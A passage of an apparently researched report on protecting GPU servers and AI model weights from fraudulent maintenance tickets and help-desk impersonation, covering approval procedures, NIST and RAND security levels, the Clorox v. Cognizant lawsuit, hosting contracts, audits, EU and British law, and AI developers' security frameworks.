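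A cloud can look for hidden links by asking what a single failure would defeat:

- **A compromised login system.** Two approvers with different security keys may still use the same single sign-on system, whose administrators can register new keys for both.
- **An intruder at the landlord.** The landlord may run the ticket portal, the doors and the cameras. The cloud should keep its own copy of the recordings so that the same intruder can't book a visit and delete the evidence.
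- **A corrupt cloud administrator.** Someone who can issue orders should not also be able to edit the list of firmware that attestation accepts.

A second approver may also check a request less carefully after seeing that a respected colleague has already agreed. Hiding the first decision until the second approver has made theirs prevents this and takes little effort.

### When service has to come back quickly

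During an outage, staff are under pressure to skip these steps, and an attacker can wait for an outage or invent one. If the normal process misses 0.6 percent of false tickets and an emergency route misses 10 percent, an attacker has a better chance with the emergency route.

Because people may be in danger, the technician should cut the power immediately, without asking anyone, if there is a fire, an electrical fault or a coolant leak. Cutting the power may stop many jobs, but it does not give anyone the data. In its guidance on dual authorization, NIST likewise asks organizations to consider the risks of requiring it when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

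Restoring service can wait for an authorization check, even at 2 a.m. Before any outage, the cloud provider should choose a few people who can authorize emergency repairs and give the data center operator their phone numbers. Suppose the ticket portal fails on the same night as a storage server needed for a training run. The operator's shift leader calls two of these people using the numbers on file. Each must name the machine and the work needed without being told either first. If their answers match, the technician can start.

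The emergency authority should cover one machine for a few hours. It can allow staff to restart the machine or replace a part, but not to remove storage, open a console session in recovery mode or change the contact list. A manufacturer's engineer who arrives at short notice can receive a temporary login. The NIST guidance reproduced by Open Security Architecture allows organizations to issue such credentials for one use or a very short period, if their risk assessment supports it.

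As soon as the work starts, the system should notify every authorized contact, whatever the hour. The next working day, someone who took no part in the repair compares the order, the calls, the recording and the serial numbers. If anything doesn't match, the cloud company takes the server out of service and replaces every credential stored on it. Attestation stays compulsory because it delays the repair by only minutes.

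The cloud should also count how often it uses this emergency route. At ten repairs a day, sending even 5 percent through it would mean about 180 emergencies a year, enough for staff to treat them as routine. A number that high would suggest that the normal process is too slow or that engineers are using the emergency route as a shortcut.

At SL5, RAND would not allow exceptions to keep a service available. Staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to diagnose a critical production fault. A commercial service would struggle to accept this, so authority to grant emergency exceptions makes more sense at lower security levels.

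### How the steps fit NIST's controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalog from which US agencies and many companies choose their security measures. FedRAMP, the US government's program for approving cloud services, lists 28 controls and enhancements for maintenance alone on its *Maintenance (MA)* page. Seven controls from the maintenance and physical-access families are the most relevant here.

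| Control | What it asks an organization to do | Where it applies in the GPU repair |
|---|---|---|
| MA-2, controlled maintenance | Approve, monitor and record the work, approve removals, erase data first, and check security controls afterward | Steps 1 to 4, 6 and 7 |
| MA-3, maintenance tools | Approve and monitor the tools that technicians use | Diagnostic laptops and USB drives in step 5 |
| MA-4, nonlocal maintenance | Approve and monitor remote sessions, require a strong login, and close sessions afterward | The BMC, and any console session |
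| MA-5, maintenance personnel | Keep a list of authorized staff or companies, and supervise people without the required access | Step 5 |
| PE-2, physical access authorizations | Keep and review a list of people allowed into the building | The check before the technician enters |
| PE-3, physical access control | Verify people at the door, log entries and control visitors | Entry, and step 5 |
| PE-16, delivery and removal | Authorize and record equipment that enters or leaves | Step 6 |

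The MA-2 text, which *MA-2 Controlled Maintenance* reproduces, applies to both on-site and remote work. It does not specify two approvers, a signed order or a failed test, so an organization could comply by having one manager approve each ticket. The extra protection in the GPU example comes mostly from making that approval harder to forge and tying it to evidence from the machine.

According to FedRAMP's *Maintenance Personnel*, MA-5 lets an organization list either individuals or whole companies as authorized to do maintenance. A GPU cloud could list its landlord without knowing which technician will come. This is practical, but it makes the cloud depend on the landlord's hiring and supervision. Naming individuals is better for servers that hold complete copies of model weights.

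Responsibility is also likely to be split between the landlord, who controls the doors and can follow the PE controls, and the cloud provider, who alone can empty a server or judge its attestation. A customer who sees that a building meets a standard should ask which company carries out each maintenance control, since the landlord's certificate may not cover work inside the server.

NIST wrote its catalog for many kinds of information systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) puts sites used to train frontier models in a separate class, because they hold so much value that capable states and skilled insiders may target them. RAND's levels fit those attackers better than NIST's catalog does.

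### What changes from SL3 to SL5

| Level | Physical measures in RAND's benchmark | Consequence for a GPU repair |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | At least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route, and regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorized devices | The landlord's technicians can still do the work, but the building owner should not run security |
| SL4 | Guards and electronic systems on every route, full entry logs, and no phones, laptops or USB drives near the protected machines | No one or two people can reach the server without further approval |
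| SL5 | Multiple armed guards, supervision for everyone, and frequent inspections for drill holes or replaced cables | Even the most trusted technician cannot work alone |

At SL4, RAND also bars third parties from the weights and from the protected machines. Read literally, this would rule out the landlord's remote-hands service and the manufacturer's field engineers. The cloud would have to train its own repair staff, or move each failed server out of the protected area before outsiders touched it.

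Thiergart and colleagues are less strict about outsiders, even though their draft is meant for SL5. They would admit vendors if someone with the highest internal clearance escorted them continuously and the organization logged everything the vendors did. Two cleared people would have to be present at all times. This rule seems more workable while only manufacturers can repair some parts, but it relies on the escort recognizing a harmful act.

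In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concludes that organizations can now build such facilities with proven technology. The newer design's narrower purpose probably explains much of the difference. It protects trained models while they answer requests, and operators must accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

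The design divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. It also uses mathematical proofs to check important components. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that changes its models and software every week would find them hard to use.

Operators can also make repairs safer by reducing the need for them. In a March 2026 presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young chose a design with few people on site, restricted physical inputs and enough tolerance for delay to run intermittently. They also argue that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefit. They may well be right about defending against a state with years to prepare, but much simpler controls would stop many of the false tickets that criminals could send.

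An ordinary GPU cloud can still delay repairs. If 2 to 5 percent of servers have a hardware failure each month, as IBM's figures suggest, a site could leave the failed ones switched off until a monthly repair day and lose an average of 1 to 2.5 percent of its capacity. A site with 500 servers would then have 10 to 25 repairs to do on one day. A qualified escort would be much easier to arrange, and any request for work on another day would stand out.

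Better hardware could eventually reduce what a technician can reach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and perform all computation on them internally. Staff could replace the whole module without gaining access to its contents. The module is still a proposal, but operators with spare capacity can already schedule a monthly repair day.

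### What AWS, Google and Microsoft publish

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft run many of their own server halls, so in those halls one company can connect the repair ticket, the technician's badge and the server's keys. The table compares the main rules each company has described publicly.

| Company | Who may enter | Controls on equipment or work |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Approved people with a business reason, for specified areas and a limited time | Keeps media that held customer data under its control until it has securely decommissioned them |
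| Google | Approved employees in specific roles, after badge and biometric checks | Tracks equipment with barcodes and asset tags, and uses metal detectors |
| Microsoft | Approved people with a business reason, for specified areas and a limited time | Screens people on the way in and out of the server floor, and films the front and back of every rack |

AWS and Microsoft also escort visitors. The three companies' rules overlap heavily with NIST's physical-access controls, and the differences may partly reflect what each company chooses to publicize. All three publish more about who may enter a hall than about how they approve individual repairs. A customer with valuable model weights should ask whether two people approve the work and whether a technician's badge opens only the area named in the ticket.

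These companies also lease space, and Google describes adding its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors at some of those sites. A customer large enough to fill a hall can insist on this, but one that rents a few racks probably can't.

### Downtime, scarce technicians and weak tenants

Extra checks add little idle time on a large cluster, though operators may object to leaving expensive GPUs unused. Suppose the checks add two hours to each of ten repairs a day on a cluster of 12,500 servers. The delays total 20 server-hours a day, so on average they keep less than one server idle. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, with eight GPUs per server, the lost time is worth $480 a day.

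This calculation depends on having spare servers and software that keeps the rest of the job running. Guo and Tomlinson describe one method in which the surviving machines repeat only the part of a training step that a failure destroyed. A startup with a single server has no spare, so two extra hours of repair would keep its service down for two more hours. It may reasonably skip the escort for a failed GPU but still insist on the steps that protect its drives.

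Staffing is a more serious problem. Based on the times in the first table, ten escorted repairs a day would add about nine and a half hours of work. Filming the repairs and reviewing the recordings would reduce this to under four hours. Covering one escort's post around the clock would take at least four people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and illness. It is cheaper to do escorted work only during the day and let failed servers wait overnight.

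Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organization may choose different security levels for different assets, depending on their value and the threats to them. A cloud provider could film work on ordinary GPU servers and reserve escorts for work on storage that holds complete models. The provider should decide this in advance, because a busy shift leader will otherwise tend to choose whichever option is available.

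Tenants often have little influence over who works on their servers. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers, and short-term local contractors often do the routine server swaps. A tenant with two racks can't require the data center operator to hire permanent staff or build a system for checking signatures.

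The customer can do much of the process without the landlord, because monitoring, internal approval, emptying the server, withdrawing its keys, and attestation all happen on systems that belong to the customer or its GPU cloud. The customer needs the landlord mainly to check the order, supervise the technician, and control what leaves the building. Some landlords sell supervision as an extra, and contract terms can cover part of the rest.

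### What a small tenant should do first

For a tenant that owns a few GPU servers in a colocation site, cost matters as much as strength. This order puts the cheapest measures with the widest effect first:

1. **Clean up the contact list.** Remove people who have left, and give everyone who remains a security key for the landlord's portal if it supports them. This may take only an afternoon, and most later checks depend on it.
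2. **Encrypt every drive and keep the keys off the server.** This still works if the landlord accepts a false ticket and hands the drive to a thief.
3. **Ask for a callback before risky work.** The landlord should phone two contacts already on file before it removes equipment, opens a console session or changes the contact list. It may refuse, but asking is free.
4. **Reduce what everyday accounts can order.** An engineer who needs restarts does not need permission to ship servers.
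5. **Empty the server and withdraw its keys before each visit.** With only a few machines, this may mean a planned outage.
6. **Compare the landlord's bills with the tenant's own orders.** Remote-hands work usually costs money, so an unexplained charge can reveal a false ticket even if an intruder deleted the emailed notices.
7. **Run attestation after every visit.** Its place on the list reflects the work of setting it up and the limited support on older hardware.

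Signed orders and qualified escorts can come later, since they need either the landlord's cooperation or staff the tenant doesn't have. A company that rents servers from a GPU cloud has even less control, so it should start with encryption, then ask the provider who can order work on its machines and how it would find out about that work.

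## Who answers when a provider's desk is deceived

If a data center operator or contractor acts on an impostor's request, the customer's contract largely determines who pays for the damage. Few of these disputes become public. The best documented one involves a company help desk rather than a data center. The household products maker Clorox is suing Cognizant, the IT contractor that reset passwords for Clorox employees.

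### Clorox v. Cognizant

Clorox hired Cognizant in 2013 to run its service desk, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox sued in California on 22 July 2025, according to Today's General Counsel's *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* (2025). The complaint alleged breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation.

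The case depends on calls from 11 August 2023, which Clorox says were recorded. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* gives Clorox's account, in which a caller posing as an employee asked for a new Okta password. The agent told the caller to connect to Clorox's private network, but the caller had no password for that either. IBTimes UK's *Clorox Says £280.53m Hack Happened After IT Staff Gave Out Logins* quotes the agent's reply: "So let me provide the password to you, OK?" The agent reset both passwords, then reset the employee's Microsoft MFA when the caller said it was not working.

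The caller phoned twice more that day about the same employee. The desk reset the Microsoft MFA and the Okta credentials again, and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The intruder used that account to study Clorox's network and pick out a second employee, who worked in IT security and whose account had privileged access. The desk reset that person's MFA in two more calls. If this description is accurate, a desk that linked calls about the same employee would have had a reason to stop at the second call.

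Clorox says it had given Cognizant a clear procedure. From January 2023, agents were supposed to direct callers to MyID, a tool for verifying identity and resetting passwords. If MyID was unavailable, the agent had to ask for the employee's username and manager's name. After a reset, the agent had to email both the employee and the manager. Clorox alleges that the desk did none of this, even though Clorox's service-desk manager met Cognizant's team managers every week.

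The fallback procedure was weak because an impostor who had researched the employee could probably have supplied a username and a manager's name. Cognizant might therefore argue that following the procedure would not have prevented the attack. Clorox could answer that the fallback applied only when MyID was down, and that an email to the manager might have exposed the first reset before the later calls.

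Clorox says it discovered the intrusion after three hours, but had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It claims $380 million in damages, of which about $49 million is the cost of repairing the damage and most of the rest is lost business. Insurance has paid $100 million, so by Clorox's figures up to $280 million remains uncovered. Clorox also wants punitive damages. CPO Magazine's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for Alleged IT Help Desk Failures* reports that Clorox also accuses Cognizant of handling the containment and response incompetently.

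Cognizant blames Clorox, whose internal cybersecurity system it called "inept" in a statement quoted in CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. It said that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it had reasonably performed, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In the statement, Cognizant does not directly deny that agents reset the accounts without checking who was calling. Its strongest argument may be about the size of the loss, because a company can design its network so that two hijacked accounts do not stop its factories.

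*Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's intentional-misrepresentation claim but let most of the suit continue. Intentional misrepresentation generally requires a statement the speaker knew to be false, whereas gross negligence requires only an extreme lack of care. The ruling lets Clorox try to prove its remaining claims, but it did not establish that the calls happened as Clorox describes or that they caused the whole loss. No verdict or settlement had become public by early December 2026.

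Several news outlets name Scattered Spider as the suspected attacker, but the case does not depend on who made the calls. A jury would have to consider what Cognizant had agreed to do, whether it did so, and how much of the damage any failure caused.

### What hosting contracts usually settle

Hosting contracts settle some of those questions in advance, usually in the provider's favor. Amazon Web Services' standard customer agreement, for example, makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorized it, except where Amazon's breach of the agreement caused it. An order from a hijacked account may therefore count as the customer's order.

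Remote-hands terms often have a similar effect, because the customer bears the consequences of an instruction the technician followed correctly. The provider may accept responsibility for a careless act, such as pulling out the wrong drive, but some terms limit even this to gross negligence. These rules are hard to apply to a false ticket because the technician can follow it exactly without being careless.

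Contracts also commonly cap the provider's liability at the fees for a set period, often 12 months, and exclude lost profits and lost data. Suppose a tenant pays $15,000 a month and a thief uses a false ticket to remove an eight-GPU server worth $300,000. A 12-month cap would limit compensation to $180,000, or 60 percent of the server's price, and the tenant would get nothing for the model weights on its drives. After the Ottawa bitcoin theft, the data center's operator offered its customer a credit.

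Liability caps often have exceptions for gross negligence, fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, and some courts refuse to enforce caps in such cases. This may help explain why Clorox pleaded gross negligence as well as breach of contract. California also generally does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract alone.

A customer can try to change these terms before signing. The middle column below describes common positions, which vary between providers.

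| Subject | Common position | What a customer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order work | Anyone using an authorized contact's account | Two named people for removals, console sessions and changes to the contact list |
| A false order | The customer's responsibility if it came from the customer's account | The provider's responsibility if staff skipped an agreed check |
| Liability cap | Several months' or a year's fees | A higher cap for skipped identity checks and lost equipment |
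| Calls and tickets | The provider keeps them for as long as it chooses | Copies on request, with a fixed retention period |
| Resets and contact changes | An email to the account holder | An immediate notice to a second contact already on file |
| Tests of the desk | Forbidden, or not mentioned | A set number of staged requests each year |
| Subcontractors | The provider may use them | The same checks, records and testing rights |

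The most useful change is to write the identity check into the contract as a specific duty. Clorox and Cognizant disagree about how far Cognizant's responsibility went. If a contract requires a landlord to call two listed contacts before removing equipment, the parties only need to establish whether the landlord made the calls, whereas a promise of "reasonable security" leaves much more to argue about.

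Call recordings can help settle that question, but the provider may delete them before the customer discovers the fraud. It would be sensible to keep most recordings for at least ninety days, and longer if the call changed a contact or a login device. Recordings contain personal information and sometimes spoken passwords, so the provider also has to restrict who can play them. A preset caller password should be changed if a recording captured it.

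A customer can test directly how a desk behaves by staging a request that the desk should refuse. The customer's tester uses only the customer's own account, and a senior manager at the provider knows about the test in advance and can stop the request before anyone changes a real server. Testing without permission could break the contract or the law, and could cause an outage if the desk carries out the request.

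Refusing one false request in a test is little evidence that a desk is reliable. If a desk wrongly accepts 5 percent of false requests, a customer would need about 60 independent tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. That is too many for a small tenant, but a GPU cloud with thousands of servers could spread them over a year and across several sites. The company should use failures to fix the procedure rather than to punish agents, because agents who expect punishment may refuse genuine callers too.

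Customers who spend little may get none of these terms. They can still ask which ones the provider offers to larger customers, and buy insurance for the remaining risk. The insurer's definitions matter, because a policy might cover hacking but exclude losses from an instruction that an employee carried out voluntarily.

### What an audit says about one phone call

When asked about their support desks, many providers send a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. These documents are useful evidence of organized security, but they don't show what an agent did on a given call.

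In a SOC 2 report, an accountant evaluates a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months, and lists any exceptions the auditor found. For a help desk, the auditor might read the reset procedure and then check a sample of tickets for signs that agents followed it.

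Suppose agents skip the identity check in 1 percent of resets and the auditor examines 25 resets at random. The sample has a 78 percent chance of containing no skipped check (0.99^25). The auditor may also miss a skipped check in the sample if the agent ticked the "identity verified" box and nobody compares the ticket with the recording.

The scope of a SOC 2 report can leave a larger gap. A GPU cloud's report may exclude the controls of its landlord or an outside help desk, which auditors call the carve-out method. The customer then needs that other company's report too. SOC 2 reports also list controls that the provider assumes its customers operate, such as removing former employees from the contact list. If the customer never reads about these controls, the provider and the customer may each think the other is operating them.

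ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited certifier checks that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls to suit them and reviews how well those controls work, then returns for yearly checks within a three-year cycle. The company lists its chosen controls in a statement of applicability. It can therefore judge a weak identity check acceptable, as it can under NIST's risk analysis for account recovery, and still earn a certificate if the certifier accepts its reasoning.

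A customer should ask for the full SOC 2 report or the statement of applicability, not just the certificate. The customer can then check whether the document covers the right building and desk, how auditors tested resets, and which exceptions they found. Recordings and staged requests are better evidence of how individual agents behave.

### Legal duties in the EU and Britain

Cybersecurity law gives regulators some power over support desks whose customers cannot negotiate terms. The EU's NIS2 directive already covers data centers, cloud providers and managed service providers, which run IT for other companies. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would do much the same but was not yet law at the start of December 2026.

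| | EU: NIS2 | Britain: the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, through national laws due by October 2024 | Returns to the House of Lords on 7 December 2026 |
| Data centers | Generally medium and large providers | Sites above 1 megawatt (MW), or above 10 MW if they serve only their owner |
| Managed service providers | Generally medium and large | Medium and large |
| First report of a serious incident | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
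| Fuller report | Within 72 hours, with a final report a month later | Within 72 hours |
| Notice to customers | Without undue delay, where appropriate | After the full report, to those probably harmed |

NIS2 requires companies to manage risks from suppliers, control access and use MFA where appropriate. Managers must approve and oversee these measures. For the most important companies, national law must allow fines of at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states missed the deadline for passing these laws, so a provider with sites in several countries may still face different rules and regulators.

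A 2024 EU regulation covering data centers, clouds and managed service providers treats compromised physical access to a data center as a significant incident, which the operator must report. An operator that opened a cage for an impostor could therefore have to report it even if nothing was missing. A wrongful password reset could also qualify if it gave an intruder access capable of causing severe disruption, but probably not if the desk reversed it within minutes.

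In Britain, the government designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but the law firm Freshfields notes that they still have no minimum statutory cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators to take appropriate and proportionate measures against security risks. The government proposed that the communications regulator Ofcom supervise them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026).

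The 1 MW threshold is low for AI. If an eight-GPU server uses about 10 kilowatts, 100 servers would reach the threshold, so the bill would cover most buildings with a substantial GPU cluster. An AI developer that runs a site only for itself would be covered at around 1,000 such servers.

The bill could also apply to outsourced desks. The trade association techUK cites IT help desks as an example of what managed service providers run. A large contractor in Cognizant's position would probably have duties under the bill for its British work, but a retailer that hired it might have none, because retail is not one of the essential services the rules cover.

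Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that providers would also have to report significant system breaches that had not yet disrupted service. This matters for support desks because an intruder with a newly reset account may do nothing visible for days. After the full report, the provider would have to identify the customers probably harmed and keep them informed.

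Seventy-two hours is still a long time for a customer to wait. The intruder in the Okta breach used BeyondTrust's session token within half an hour of its upload. Contracts should therefore require much faster warnings about resets and suspicious tickets than the law does. The warnings also have to be easy to verify, because a message telling customers to change their passwords looks like phishing. In a survey by Exclaimer, which sells email products, 46 percent of British adults had questioned whether a message was genuine, according to Business Quarter. A provider can easily let customers verify a warning by posting the same notice in its portal.

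The bill's timetable has slipped repeatedly. In October 2026 the House of Lords defeated the government over regular reviews of the law and a register of hostile foreign powers (Martin, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, 2026). On 24 November the House of Commons rejected one of the Lords' changes by 260 votes to 98 (Ayes and Noes, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

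The new duties will not begin as soon as the bill passes. The law firm Gowling WLG expects the government to start them through secondary legislation and to write new codes of practice, and Baker McKenzie (2026) expects them to take full effect by 2028. Specific rules on resets and remote-hands orders would fit naturally in the codes. Without such rules, a provider and its regulator could disagree about whether a callback is a "proportionate" measure. Martin also reports that a Lords committee has called the bill a useful baseline but limited in scope.

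Neither law is mainly a way for customers to recover their losses. Regulators can investigate and fine a provider, but the money does not go to the tenant whose server disappeared. A regulator's findings might help the tenant's lawsuit, which would still depend heavily on the contract.

### What AI developers promise about their hosts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework describing how they will protect their most capable models. They revise these documents often, so commitments from 2025 may have changed.

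Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the most direct about outside hosts. In the May 2025 version, the company committed to documenting how models under its ASL-3 security standard would meet the same criteria in a partner's environment, even if the partner used different safeguards. The standard is meant to stop organized criminals but not sophisticated insiders. Anthropic did not explain how it would classify a host's technician who was bribed or deceived, for example by a false ticket.

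OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists security controls for models with high-risk capabilities, including restricted access, supply-chain security and outside audits. OpenAI's 2024 proposal for secure AI infrastructure went further, recommending two-person rules, constant monitoring and a ban on carrying data-storage devices in or out of data centers. These measures would hinder several kinds of remote-hands misuse, but OpenAI presented them as directions for the industry and did not promise that every company hosting its models would follow them.

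Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones as a model's capabilities become more dangerous, so outsiders have a more definite standard to compare its practice against. At SL4, RAND would keep third parties away from the weights and the machines that hold them. Google runs many of its own data centers, which makes such a rule easier to follow, but the framework does not explain how the rule would apply in leased buildings.

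None of the three frameworks specifies who may order physical work on a server holding model weights, how a host's desk must verify that person, or how quickly the host must report a wrongful reset. The developers may have strict private contracts covering these points, and they have good reasons to keep names, sites and exact procedures secret. They could still disclose whether two people must approve the removal of storage, whether their audits cover hosts' support desks, and how many staged requests those desks wrongly accepted in the past year.
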